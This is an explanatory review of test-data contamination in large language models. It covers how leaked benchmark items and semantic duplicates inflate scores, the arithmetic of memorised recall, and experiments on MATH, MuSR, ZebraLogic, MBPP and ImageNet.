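# Training on leaked test data: inflated benchmark scores and losses on other tasks

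## What leaks, and what counts as in or out of distribution

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of large language models (LLMs) publish their models' benchmark scores, and other people use them to decide which model is better at mathematics, programming or answering questions. Data leakage, or contamination, occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's test items or close equivalents. Training on this material can raise the model's benchmark score without making it more capable, and can make it worse on other inputs.

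### From a score to an ability

The particular questions in a benchmark rarely matter to anyone. If a model answers 90% of a set of school arithmetic problems, the interesting claim is that it would answer about 90% of similar problems that nobody put in the set. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what this step requires. The published figure is an average over the evaluation set D:

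R̂(f) = (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

Here f(x) is the model's answer to item x, y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The evaluator wants to know R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the expected error on a fresh item from the same population. The average loss on the evaluation items is a good estimate of R(f) if the evaluation data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, uses the corresponding terms benchmark accuracy (on the benchmark's own questions) and generalized accuracy (on the wider population of similar questions).

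Leakage means the test data is no longer independent of the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by looking at the answer key first. Nobody can tell the students apart by score alone, and someone evaluating a language model usually cannot inspect its training data to check for leakage.

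A lower score on new items does not by itself prove that test data leaked. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a case in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, using its original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same, and the researchers attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the images.

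The second step, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation, is to infer from one benchmark how a model will do on other benchmarks of the same ability. This step needs its own evidence, and a leak can invalidate it while the earlier step remains valid. Suppose training on half of a benchmark raises accuracy equally on both halves. Generalized accuracy has then risen, since the model does better on new items of that kind, but the model may still be no better at anything outside that benchmark's style.

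### The forms a leak takes

The simplest form of leak is a training example that copies a test item word for word, apart from formatting. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish such exact copies from semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test item in different words or form. A training example counts as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. In the public training data of the model Olmo 3, they found a function that does the same job but has different variable names and uses recursion where the benchmark's solution uses a stack.

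Most filters look for shared runs of words or characters, so they miss cases like this. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item, and no single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicate pairs.

In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) list other kinds of altered copies: masked copies (part of the item is missing), noised copies (a paraphrase, or the answer before the question) and augmented copies (extra context or added wrong options). They count all of these as contamination because each gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. They do not count test questions without their answers.

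Many benchmarks come with a separate set of items for training, and researchers disagree about whether using this training split counts as contamination. Palavalli and colleagues say that it clearly does not. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, take a middle position. They say that comparisons among models that all used the split remain fair, but that nobody can then claim that a model does the task without having trained for it. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, do count it as contamination. They call it domain-level contamination, a term that covers any leaked data from the same distribution as the test.

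Their results suggest that a definition won't settle what counts as in or out of distribution, because training on leaked items can raise scores on other items from the same benchmark nearly as much as on the leaked items themselves, or only a little. They compared a contaminated model with a clean one, a copy trained the same way without the leaked data. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the clean copy of Mistral-7B got 29% of the leaked items right and the contaminated copy 98%. At the domain level, where the test items come from the same benchmark as the leaked items but don't overlap with them, the figures were 27% and 86%. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the domain-level score rose only from 41% to 48%.

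Training on a benchmark's prompts and answer formats is a weaker kind of exposure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reports that 21.1% of benchmarks require a specific output format that can itself be hard for models, so a model that has practised the format scores higher without knowing more about the subject. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of the evaluation during training. They don't consider this malpractice, but they show that it confounds comparisons between models because some developers do more of it than others.

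Angulo and colleagues add two ways that answers can leak even if the test is kept secret and none of its items enter the training data. A private medical benchmark may be based on published case reports that are already in the training data, and a forecasting question may concern an event whose outcome became public before the training data's cutoff. Their taxonomy also covers answers that a model looks up during the test, but that is a separate problem because no training takes place.

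### How leaks enter training

Test data can leak into any stage of an LLM's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones.

Web crawls pick up benchmarks because people post them publicly. Sainz and colleagues cite C4, a pretraining collection found to contain the test splits of several benchmarks from the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later case. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software bugs from public repositories. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks, and all three reproduced the original human fix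 or details of the task text for some of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

In SFT, the most commonly suspected source of leakage is text that another model wrote. If the teacher model trained on a benchmark, its outputs can pass the material to the student, but this can be hard to confirm. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports widespread resemblance between synthetic programming exercises and the problems in MBPP and a similar benchmark, HumanEval. It leaves open whether this is leakage or a result of generating millions of exercises when few distinct short problems are possible.

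Benchmarks also leak into RL data. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, in the RL data of Olmo 3, whose developers have since corrected the error. Companies may also retrain on what users type into a chatbot, including test items that researchers enter to evaluate it. Restricting access to a benchmark at best slows the leakage. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that even gated benchmarks can reach models indirectly, through aggregated datasets, imitation of other models or continued pretraining.

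Some developers now check for more than matching text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact overlap, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning.

Experimenters studying a leak have to create one, and many use LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), a fine-tuning method that needs few computing resources. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two small matrices B and A, so that the new weights are W + (α/r)BA, where r is the small inner dimension of BA and α scales the change. The leaked information stays in the small matrices, and the frozen original can serve as the clean model.

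### Five distances from the leak

How much harm a leak does to an evaluation depends on where the evaluator looks. Suppose that the following item, from an imaginary benchmark of school arithmetic, was in a model's training data: "A bakery packs 84 rolls into bags of 6 and sells each bag for 3 dollars. How much does it earn if it sells every bag?" An evaluator could test the model at any of these distances:

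| Distance | Invented test item | Relation to the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Seen item | The bakery question, unchanged | Identical |
| Reworded seen item | "Eighty-four rolls go into half-dozen bags at 3 dollars a bag. What do all the bags bring in?" | Same problem, new wording |
| Unseen item, same benchmark | "A coach buys 5 nets at 12 dollars each and pays with a 100-dollar note. How much change does she get?" | Same source and style |
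| Sister benchmark | "A ferry charges adults 7 euros and children 4. What do 2 adults and 3 children pay? (A) 22 (B) 26 (C) 29" | Same ability, different makers and format |
| Unrelated task | "Translate into French: The train leaves at noon." | Different ability |

A model that has only stored the string "42 dollars" next to the bakery question will answer the top row correctly but may fail the next. If it has learned how this benchmark's problems are built, it may do well on every row down to the problem about the coach and her nets, but gain nothing on the ferry problem. A spurious gain is a rise in score that does not carry over to new items testing the same ability. The sister benchmark is the most useful check for one, because its items come from a new source and have new content.

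### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

In-distribution data come from the same source as the leaked data and were made in the same way. The term "out-of-distribution" is ambiguous because researchers use it for two different things.

"Out of distribution" usually describes the test inputs. The evaluator keeps the same leak and tests on inputs less like it, further down the table. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term this way for their control benchmarks, such as HumanEval after a leak of MBPP. Even in this sense, papers draw the line in different places. *EnvHarness* (2026) uses "OOD" for the unseen split that comes with ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Tasks in that split pair objects and containers in ways that the training tasks do not. That is hardly further from the leak than the third row of the table, and a good result there is little evidence of how a model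 would do on a sister benchmark.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, apply the term to the leaked data instead. They keep the test fixed (recommending films from the MovieLens-1M dataset or books from Amazon's) and vary what the model trains on beforehand. The in-domain part of the leak is a 10% sample of the target dataset, including some of its test data. The out-of-domain part is six times as large and is drawn equally from six other datasets, covering subjects such as music, news and location check-ins. They report that leaks can raise or lower the score, depending on the domain.

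Both designs train a model on one thing and test it on something distant, but they measure different effects, so their results are not interchangeable. Training on a leaked benchmark and testing on unrelated tasks shows what the leak does to the model's other abilities while its score on that benchmark goes up. Training on unrelated data and testing on the benchmark shows whether that data changes the benchmark score. Music-listening records, for example, are not strictly a leak with respect to a film test, because they contain none of its items. A sentence such as "out-of-distribution contamination lowers performance" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows whether the test or the added training data was out of distribution.

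### Gain, no change and loss

At every distance from the leaked test, the contaminated model can score above the clean model, level with it or below it. People often confuse the last two. For example, a clean model might score 60% on both an arithmetic benchmark and its sister benchmark, while a contaminated copy scores 80% on the leaked benchmark and still 60% on the sister. The gain did not transfer, but nothing got worse. Users get the model they would have had anyway, with a misleading score. If the copy instead scores 52% on the sister, it has degraded, and users get a worse model. The degradation is 8 points, the difference between the two models on the sister benchmark. The 28-point gap between the contaminated copy's own two scores also includes 20 points of inflation.

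In Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on Olmo 3, scores rose, stayed about the same or fell, depending on the benchmark. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score on HumanEval, a related benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Duplicates of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, added about 20 points on MuSR but left TrueDetective, another detective benchmark, roughly unchanged at 28%. Random guessing gets about 24% on TrueDetective, so the score had little room to fall and is poor evidence that no damage occurred. Training on ZebraLogic puzzles with shuffled clues, substituted categories and new wording lowered accuracy on the original puzzles from 36.9% to about 28%.

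The HumanEval score fell from 55.3% to 49.2% after training on exact copies of MBPP. Each score has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the 6-point fall is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, and is too small to distinguish from no change using the published numbers.

These comparisons use the model before any fine-tuning as the baseline, so some of the change in scores may come from fine-tuning itself. In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained a copy of Olmo 3 on ordinary data, without the leak, for comparison. Its accuracy on one half of MuSR fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training.

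## How memorised answers raise a score

Score gains on questions the model saw in training are the easiest to explain. A model can answer a question correctly without working it out if it has trained on that question often enough to reproduce the memorised solution in full.

### From repeated exposure to recall

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

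Most sentences can continue in many ways, so a model trained on ordinary text spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A benchmark solution that occurs a hundred times in the training data continues the same way every time, and each exposure shifts more probability onto that continuation. Eventually, given only a question about a bakery and its 84 rolls, the model can reproduce the worked answer token by token without doing any division or multiplication.

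Long solutions are harder to recall than short ones. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write the chance of producing a particular text as the product of the chances of its tokens. For T tokens after a given prompt:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The probability that a model recites a memorised solution exactly is the product of its token probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier tokens were correct. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the model recites a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Raising the probability per token by less than one percentage point, to 0.999, increases the figure for the 400-token solution to 67%.

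These figures apply when the software draws each token at random according to its probability. Many evaluators instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The chance of producing any particular text is then either 1 or 0, as Cooper and colleagues point out. A token with a probability of 0.6 is always chosen, because no other token can be more probable, but the output departs from the memorised text as soon as a memorised token ranks second. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which greedy decoding reproduces 36 tokens of a passage, misses the next because the model ranks it second, and continues to diverge from the original. A mathematics solution that diverges like this can still be marked correct if the grader checks only the final answer.

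### Why multiple choice needs less memory

On multiple-choice items, the evaluator often computes the probability of each option and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Suppose the bakery question offers 14, 42, 84 and 252 dollars, and a clean model gives these answers probabilities of 5%, 4%, 2% and 1%. It picks 14, which is the number of bags. If a few exposures lift "42" from 4% to 6%, the model gets the item right, even though random sampling would produce "42" only about one time in 17.

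A few copies of a question in the training data are enough to raise a model's score on it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven benchmarks with fixed answer options. Their 350-million-parameter model correctly answered 44.7% of unseen questions, 55.7% of those that had appeared 4 times in training, 69.9% of those that had appeared 12 times, and 95.5% of those that had appeared 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which also leaked questions from seven benchmarks, again found that the inflation grew with the number of repetitions.

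Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, compared short and long recall within the same models. They inserted test items and prose passages up to 256 times into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting test items once was enough to raise accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA, two multiple-choice tests of everyday common sense. Word-for-word recall took many more copies. Given the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model was measurably better at reproducing the next 100 only from 16 copies, although its loss on the passages had already dropped at 4 copies.

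One copy of the test data also raised accuracy on PopQA, where the model must write out the answer to a short factual question. So the number of tokens the model must reproduce exactly seems to matter more than whether the test is multiple-choice.

### A hundred copies of MATH

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect of leaked test data when a model has to write a full solution. They used the test set of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, which has 5,000 problems with worked solutions, or about 1.4 million tokens. They trained models of 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters from random weights, using the architecture of the Qwen 3 family of open models. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget.

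They mixed 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the test set into this training text and removed the same amount of web text to keep the total constant. They trained one model for each combination, which tightly controls the number of copies but doesn't measure how much results vary from run to run.

The score was the share of problems where the model's final answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. The standard scoring software had a bug that made it mark only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions as correct. Schaeffer and colleagues had the bug fixed before reporting their results.

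With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored close to the clean baseline, which is almost zero. At around 100 copies the score jumped to its ceiling, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model, similar in size and amount of training to the largest model here, gained 25 points at just 12 copies. The two experiments used different benchmarks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is in the direction expected from the recall arithmetic.

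The loss moved long before the score did. For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the test-set losses of the different model sizes:

L = E + C₀ · C^(−a)

C is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ and a are fitted constants. The second term shrinks as C grows, so E is the value that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. The fitted value of E fell from 3.594 with no leak to 0.0347 with 316 copies. The correct token's typical probability, e^(−E), therefore rose from under 3% to about 97%.

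With just one leaked copy of the test data, nearly every model had a loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that, under the usual assumptions about such curves, one leaked copy can lower the loss more than infinite computation on clean data. This inference relies heavily on an extrapolation from five small models. If 3.594 were the true limit, even a model trained on clean data with unlimited computation would give the right next token in a worked solution a typical probability of less than 3%, which is hard to believe for text as regular as algebra. It is safer to read 3.594 as the level at which the curve for these small models flattens out. Still, a single copy clearly lowered the loss, even though the benchmark score stayed near zero.

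### Reworded and renumbered problems

Schaeffer and colleagues then changed the test problems in two ways. In one version they reworded each problem but kept its numbers and logic, so the memorised answer was still correct. In the other they kept the wording but changed the numbers, which changed the answer. Scores fell to the clean baseline in both cases, at every model size. No reported score, for doses of up to 316 copies, was above 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000.

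The collapse on renumbered problems shows that the models had not learned to solve this kind of problem, but nobody would expect models this small to do so. The reworded problems are more informative because the models only had to connect a familiar problem in new words to an answer they had stored. They failed because they had memorised each answer as part of a string of tokens that began with the exact wording of the question.

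Larger models are less brittle than this. Training on semantic duplicates was enough to raise Olmo 3's score on MuSR, and some models gain on unseen items from the same benchmark. An auditor who rewords a test to check for memorisation should therefore expect the score to fall sharply only if the model memorised the wording as literally as in this case.

### Temperature and solution length

Evaluators can also change how the model picks tokens by setting the temperature τ, which divides the model's raw token scores before the software turns them into probabilities. Temperature 0 is greedy decoding, temperature 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them.

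Small changes in token probability compound over a long solution. Suppose each correct token has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival has 0.01. At a sampling temperature of τ = 0.5, the correct token's probability rises to about 0.9999, and the model reproduces a 400-token solution without error 96% of the time. At τ = 1, it does so 2% of the time. At τ = 1.5, the correct token's probability falls to 0.955, and the model reproduces even a 100-token solution about 1% of the time.

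Schaeffer and colleagues tested sampling temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Scores held steady up to about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Between temperatures 0 and 1, the already tiny scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test set fell by about half. The scores of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of up to 40, to the level of models trained without the test set.

Raising the temperature reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. At 316 copies, going from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. The product rule predicts a similar drop. If 55% of 100-token solutions remain correct, then 0.55⁴, or about 9%, of 400-token solutions should. With greedy decoding and heavy contamination, length made almost no difference to accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues are inconsistent about when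 the decline is exponential, placing it at low contamination in their main text but at high contamination and high temperature in a figure caption.

The plain product rule treats every token as equally risky, but a memorised solution usually gets easier to continue as it goes on, because there is more preceding text to identify it. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore let the loss on token t shrink with its position:

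L_t ≈ ε + A · t^(−α)

Here ε is the loss that remains however long the text gets, A sets the size of the part that shrinks, and α sets how fast it shrinks. Adding up the losses over T tokens gives the chance of producing the whole solution:

P(T) ≈ exp[ −ε(T − 1) − (A / (1 − α)) · (T^(1−α) − 1) ]

They distinguish three regimes. The parameter values in this table are invented to show how each one behaves.

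| Regime | Example values | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially fast decoherence (ε above 0) | ε = 0.01, A = 0 | 37% | 2% |
| Brittle memorisation (ε near 0, α at most 1) | A = 0.05, α = 0.5 | 41% | 15% |
| Deterministic lock-in (ε near 0, α above 1) | A = 0.5, α = 2 | 61% | 61% |

In lock-in, as the model reproduces a memorised solution, its chance of producing a wrong token falls quickly enough that little risk of a slip builds up. If it gets the opening right, it will almost certainly reproduce the rest.

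Changing the temperature τ can move a model from one regime to another, because the exponent becomes roughly α/τ. A model with α = 0.8 is brittle at temperature 1 but locks in at temperature 0.5, where its exponent is about 1.6. Evaluating at low temperature can therefore make memorisation seem more robust than it is.

The formula fits most of the models but fails at the extremes. In the largest and most contaminated models, the loss is around 0.001 per token, which corresponds to the per-token probability of 0.999 used earlier, but it rises again late in long solutions. Only 100 of the 5,000 solutions reach token 800, and these appear to be harder to memorise than the rest. It is therefore an extrapolation to say that models can recall solutions of any length.

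Schaeffer and colleagues showed that models fail to recite memorised answers when sampled at high temperature. They call this sampling a "truth serum" that separates memorisation from real ability, but they didn't test whether real ability survives it, because none of their models could actually solve the problems. Random token choices can also introduce errors into a real derivation.

### More training after the leak

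Schaeffer and colleagues also trained models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text, all of it fresh. The extra text lowered the test-set loss of clean models and raised that of heavily contaminated ones. It began to raise the loss at 32 copies of the test set for the 34-million-parameter model, but at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter one. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that larger models lose the benefit of a leak more readily. The larger model may instead have had more benefit to lose, since it gained more from each copy. Bordt and colleagues had already found that further training dilutes the effect of leaked multiple-choice questions.

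Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test-set loss of models that had earlier seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, made no difference to those that had seen 10, and raised the loss of those that had seen more.

SFT lowered the loss on renumbered problems, which the models had never seen, in 14 of 17 conditions, by as much as 2.8. The models were learning something general about the problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised. In the heavily contaminated models, the forgetting had the larger effect on the test-set loss, so that loss rose even though the models were improving. A developer who saw only the test-set loss would conclude that training had made the model worse.

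### How far this is from an accidental leak

The proportion of leaked test data in this experiment is very high. A hundred copies of the MATH test set make up about 21% of the training data for the 34-million-parameter model and 2% for the 344-million-parameter one. At 3,162 copies, nearly two thirds of the largest model's training data is leaked. Wei and colleagues put Llama 3's training corpus at 15 trillion tokens, and a developer would need more than 200,000 copies to reach even 2% of a corpus that size.

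A leak may still be harmful in a large model. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies is memorised less strongly in a larger corpus, but that larger models memorise from fewer copies. The MATH experiment covers too small a range of sizes to show how these two effects balance in a commercial model. The threshold of about 100 copies is specific to these models and this benchmark.

The near-zero baseline is a more serious limit for studying harm, because the score had almost no room to fall, even less than on TrueDetective. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about degradation, though it is good evidence of how recall inflates a score.

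### When the stored answer is wrong

Memorisation raises a score only if the memorised answer matches the answer key. Leaked benchmark text usually includes the correct answer, so experiments on language models rarely test what happens when the two differ. Image classification has a case where they do.

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet for images that also appear in its training set. They found 789 identical images, 778 of which (98.61%) had a different label in the training set. They then measured the accuracy of two standard classifiers, ResNet50 and ResNet152, trained on the training images and labels.

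| Validation images | Number | ResNet50 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| Identical to a training image, same label | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Identical, different label | 778 | 29.2% | 30.7% |
| Nearly identical, same label | 812 | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| Nearly identical, different label | 868 | 31.0% | 32.3% |

Leaving out the 789 identical images raises ResNet50's overall accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%, so this leak made the model look slightly worse than it was.

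Memorisation probably doesn't explain all of the 50-point drop. A picture with two different labels may well be ambiguous, and a clean model might struggle with it too. Ramos and colleagues had no clean copy to compare, but they did test OpenCLIP, which learned from web images and their captions instead of ImageNet's labels. It classified 60.2% of its 271 identical leaked images correctly, compared with 54.2% of the whole validation set. Seeing a test picture in training therefore doesn't lower accuracy by itself, so the conflicting labels probably caused at least part of the drop.

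Wei and colleagues found a similar effect in text. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, comes in pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. The researchers included one sentence from a pair in the training data and tested the models on the second. The models did worse on these second sentences than on sentences from pairs they had never seen, as one would expect if they were reusing the memorised answer where it was wrong.

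## Gains that reach unseen items of the same benchmark

Training on some of a benchmark's items often raises a model's score on the others, even though memorised answers don't help with unseen questions. The items usually come from the same makers and are written by the same procedure, so they share a layout, an answer format and a typical solution method. A model that learns these features from a sample that includes the bakery question may do better on the question about the coach and her nets, but not on the one about ferry fares.

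The gain extends to held-out items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks, a pattern Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. An evaluator who keeps back half of a benchmark as a check won't notice anything wrong, because the score on that half rises too.

### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 to see how much material of this kind real training data contains. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from three later stages: SFT, preference training (in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and RL. They represented each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then ranked the texts by cosine similarity to each test item, a measure that is 1 for embeddings pointing in the same direction and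 near 0 for unrelated ones.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, classified which of the close matches were semantic duplicates. Two smaller models, fine-tuned on its labels, then did this at scale. Compared with Gemini's labels, they missed about one duplicate in nine for MBPP and one in six for CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, and rarely marked other matches as duplicates.

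The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the CodeForces test set. The CodeForces figure drops to 28% if the search checks only the closest text to each problem. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since nobody can run this search on a model whose training data is secret.

Their definition of a duplicate is broad, though. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs they classified, the problems have different statements and share only an algorithm. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training text asks for the largest sum of any unbroken run in a list of integers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes the second. The standard solution to both, Kadane's algorithm,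 is commonly taught in programming courses, and learning it there isn't cheating. Near-verbatim restatements made up only 15% of the CodeForces pairs and 2% of the MBPP pairs. The headline figures therefore combine leaked test problems with material closer to ordinary coursework.

### Why word-matching filters miss them

Spiesberger and colleagues looked up the published filtering procedures for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers name compares strings, usually n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens). Where they give a value for n, it is between 10 and 20. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic check, and it gives no details.

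Filtering by matching runs of words fails on the reworded bakery question because the longest run it shares with the original is "3 dollars". A filter that catches two-word matches would remove most web text, while one that requires 13 matching words in a row would miss the duplicate.

Embeddings do better, but they don't give a clean cut-off either. In the Olmo 3 search, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8. A person or a model has to read the pairs in between, which is a lot of work with hundreds of millions of texts. The semantic check in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* covers a far smaller set of training tasks. It compares task instructions with problem statements and leaves out the reference answers, so it should catch rewording but could miss pairs that share only a solution.

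### Training on half of MuSR

To test whether duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The clearest case is MuSR, because the search for duplicates had found nothing like its items in Olmo 3's training data, so the starting model was uncontaminated.

The experiment used 250 MuSR items, each a long murder mystery with two suspects. MuSR's makers had generated each story from a logic tree, which sets out the facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, so Spiesberger and colleagues could make three kinds of duplicate, each less similar to the original than the last. The first is a new story written from the same tree. The second changes one branch that doesn't affect the answer, and the third changes every branch about the innocent suspect. The researchers trained Olmo 3 to imitate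 worked solutions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, one for each training item.

The table gives accuracy in percent for this experiment and for its counterparts on ZebraLogic and MBPP. The scores without fine-tuning are for the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Sister benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | No fine-tuning | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 (TrueDetective) |
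| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | No fine-tuning | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 (ARC Challenge) |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Shuffled, substituted and reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP | No fine-tuning | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 (HumanEval) |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
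| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, scores on the two halves were within a point of each other every time, so recall of particular answers can explain very little of the gain. It also made almost no difference whether the model trained on the original mysteries or on rewritten ones. Olmo 3 probably learned to go through the means, motive and opportunity of both suspects and to ignore facts that are merely suspicious.

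Part of the gain came from the teacher model. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions instead of Claude Opus 4.5, Olmo 3's accuracy reached only 81% to 83%. GPT-4.1 mini scores 84.0% on MuSR and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6%, so in both cases the student ended up a few points below its teacher. Olmo 3 was learning from a stronger model how to reason about these stories, so newly generated mysteries with equally good solutions might have helped just as much.

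Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the texts in its own training data that were closest to MuSR by embedding. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 69%, and they conclude that similarity of topic is not enough. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the same paper, puts the closest matches at a similarity of only about 0.4. The control is weak because none of the texts were MuSR-like mysteries, so it can't separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of any training on mysteries of this type.

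TrueDetective is also a weak control, because a score near chance hides losses and can also hide gains. The paper that introduced the benchmark describes it as undoable for GPT-3 and challenging even for GPT-4, and the Olmo 3 model here has only 7 billion parameters. The model could have become somewhat better at weighing evidence without solving any more of these cases.

### ZebraLogic and MBPP

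On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the unseen half, so more than half of the gain carried over. Training on rewritten puzzles barely raised accuracy, and the most heavily rewritten ones lowered it. In the draft, Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the accumulated changes. Turning colours into shapes alters the teacher's reasoning as well as the puzzle, and all three changes together may make the training data too different from the test.

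Another possible reason is that the starting model was already contaminated, since about half of these puzzles were in Olmo 3's RL data. The developers report that ZebraLogic accuracy rose from 28.4% before the RL stage to 32.9% after it, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the increase. Some of the 36.9% baseline may therefore come from recall, which almost any further training could weaken. Fine-tuning on texts that only resembled the puzzles lowered accuracy to 22.9%, more than fine-tuning on any of the duplicates did.

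Whatever caused these losses, they were small on general tests. After training on MuSR or ZebraLogic, Olmo 3 lost no more than 2 points on any of six multiple-choice tests. One of these is ARC Challenge, which Spiesberger and colleagues also use as ZebraLogic's sister benchmark, although its grade-school science questions have little in common with logic grids.

The MBPP results come closest to plain recall. Exact copies added 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, while semantic duplicates seem to have added 8.7 and 7.2. The gains from semantic duplicates look like shallow generalization, but the numbers are noisy, with a standard error of about 3.4 points on each score. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored about 6 points higher on the unseen half than on the seen half. Its real starting point on the unseen half was therefore nearer 49% than 46%, which leaves a gain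 of 4 or 5 points from semantic duplicates and none from exact copies.

The fall on HumanEval after training on exact copies is too small to distinguish from chance. After training on semantic duplicates, the score rises by nearly 12 points, or 19 of the benchmark's 164 problems. Two independent scores on a test of this size must differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, though a problem-by-problem comparison of the two models could detect a smaller difference. The rise is just over the 11-point threshold, but it is one of 15 comparisons with sister benchmarks in this set of experiments, and one difference of that size among 15 would not be very surprising by chance alone.

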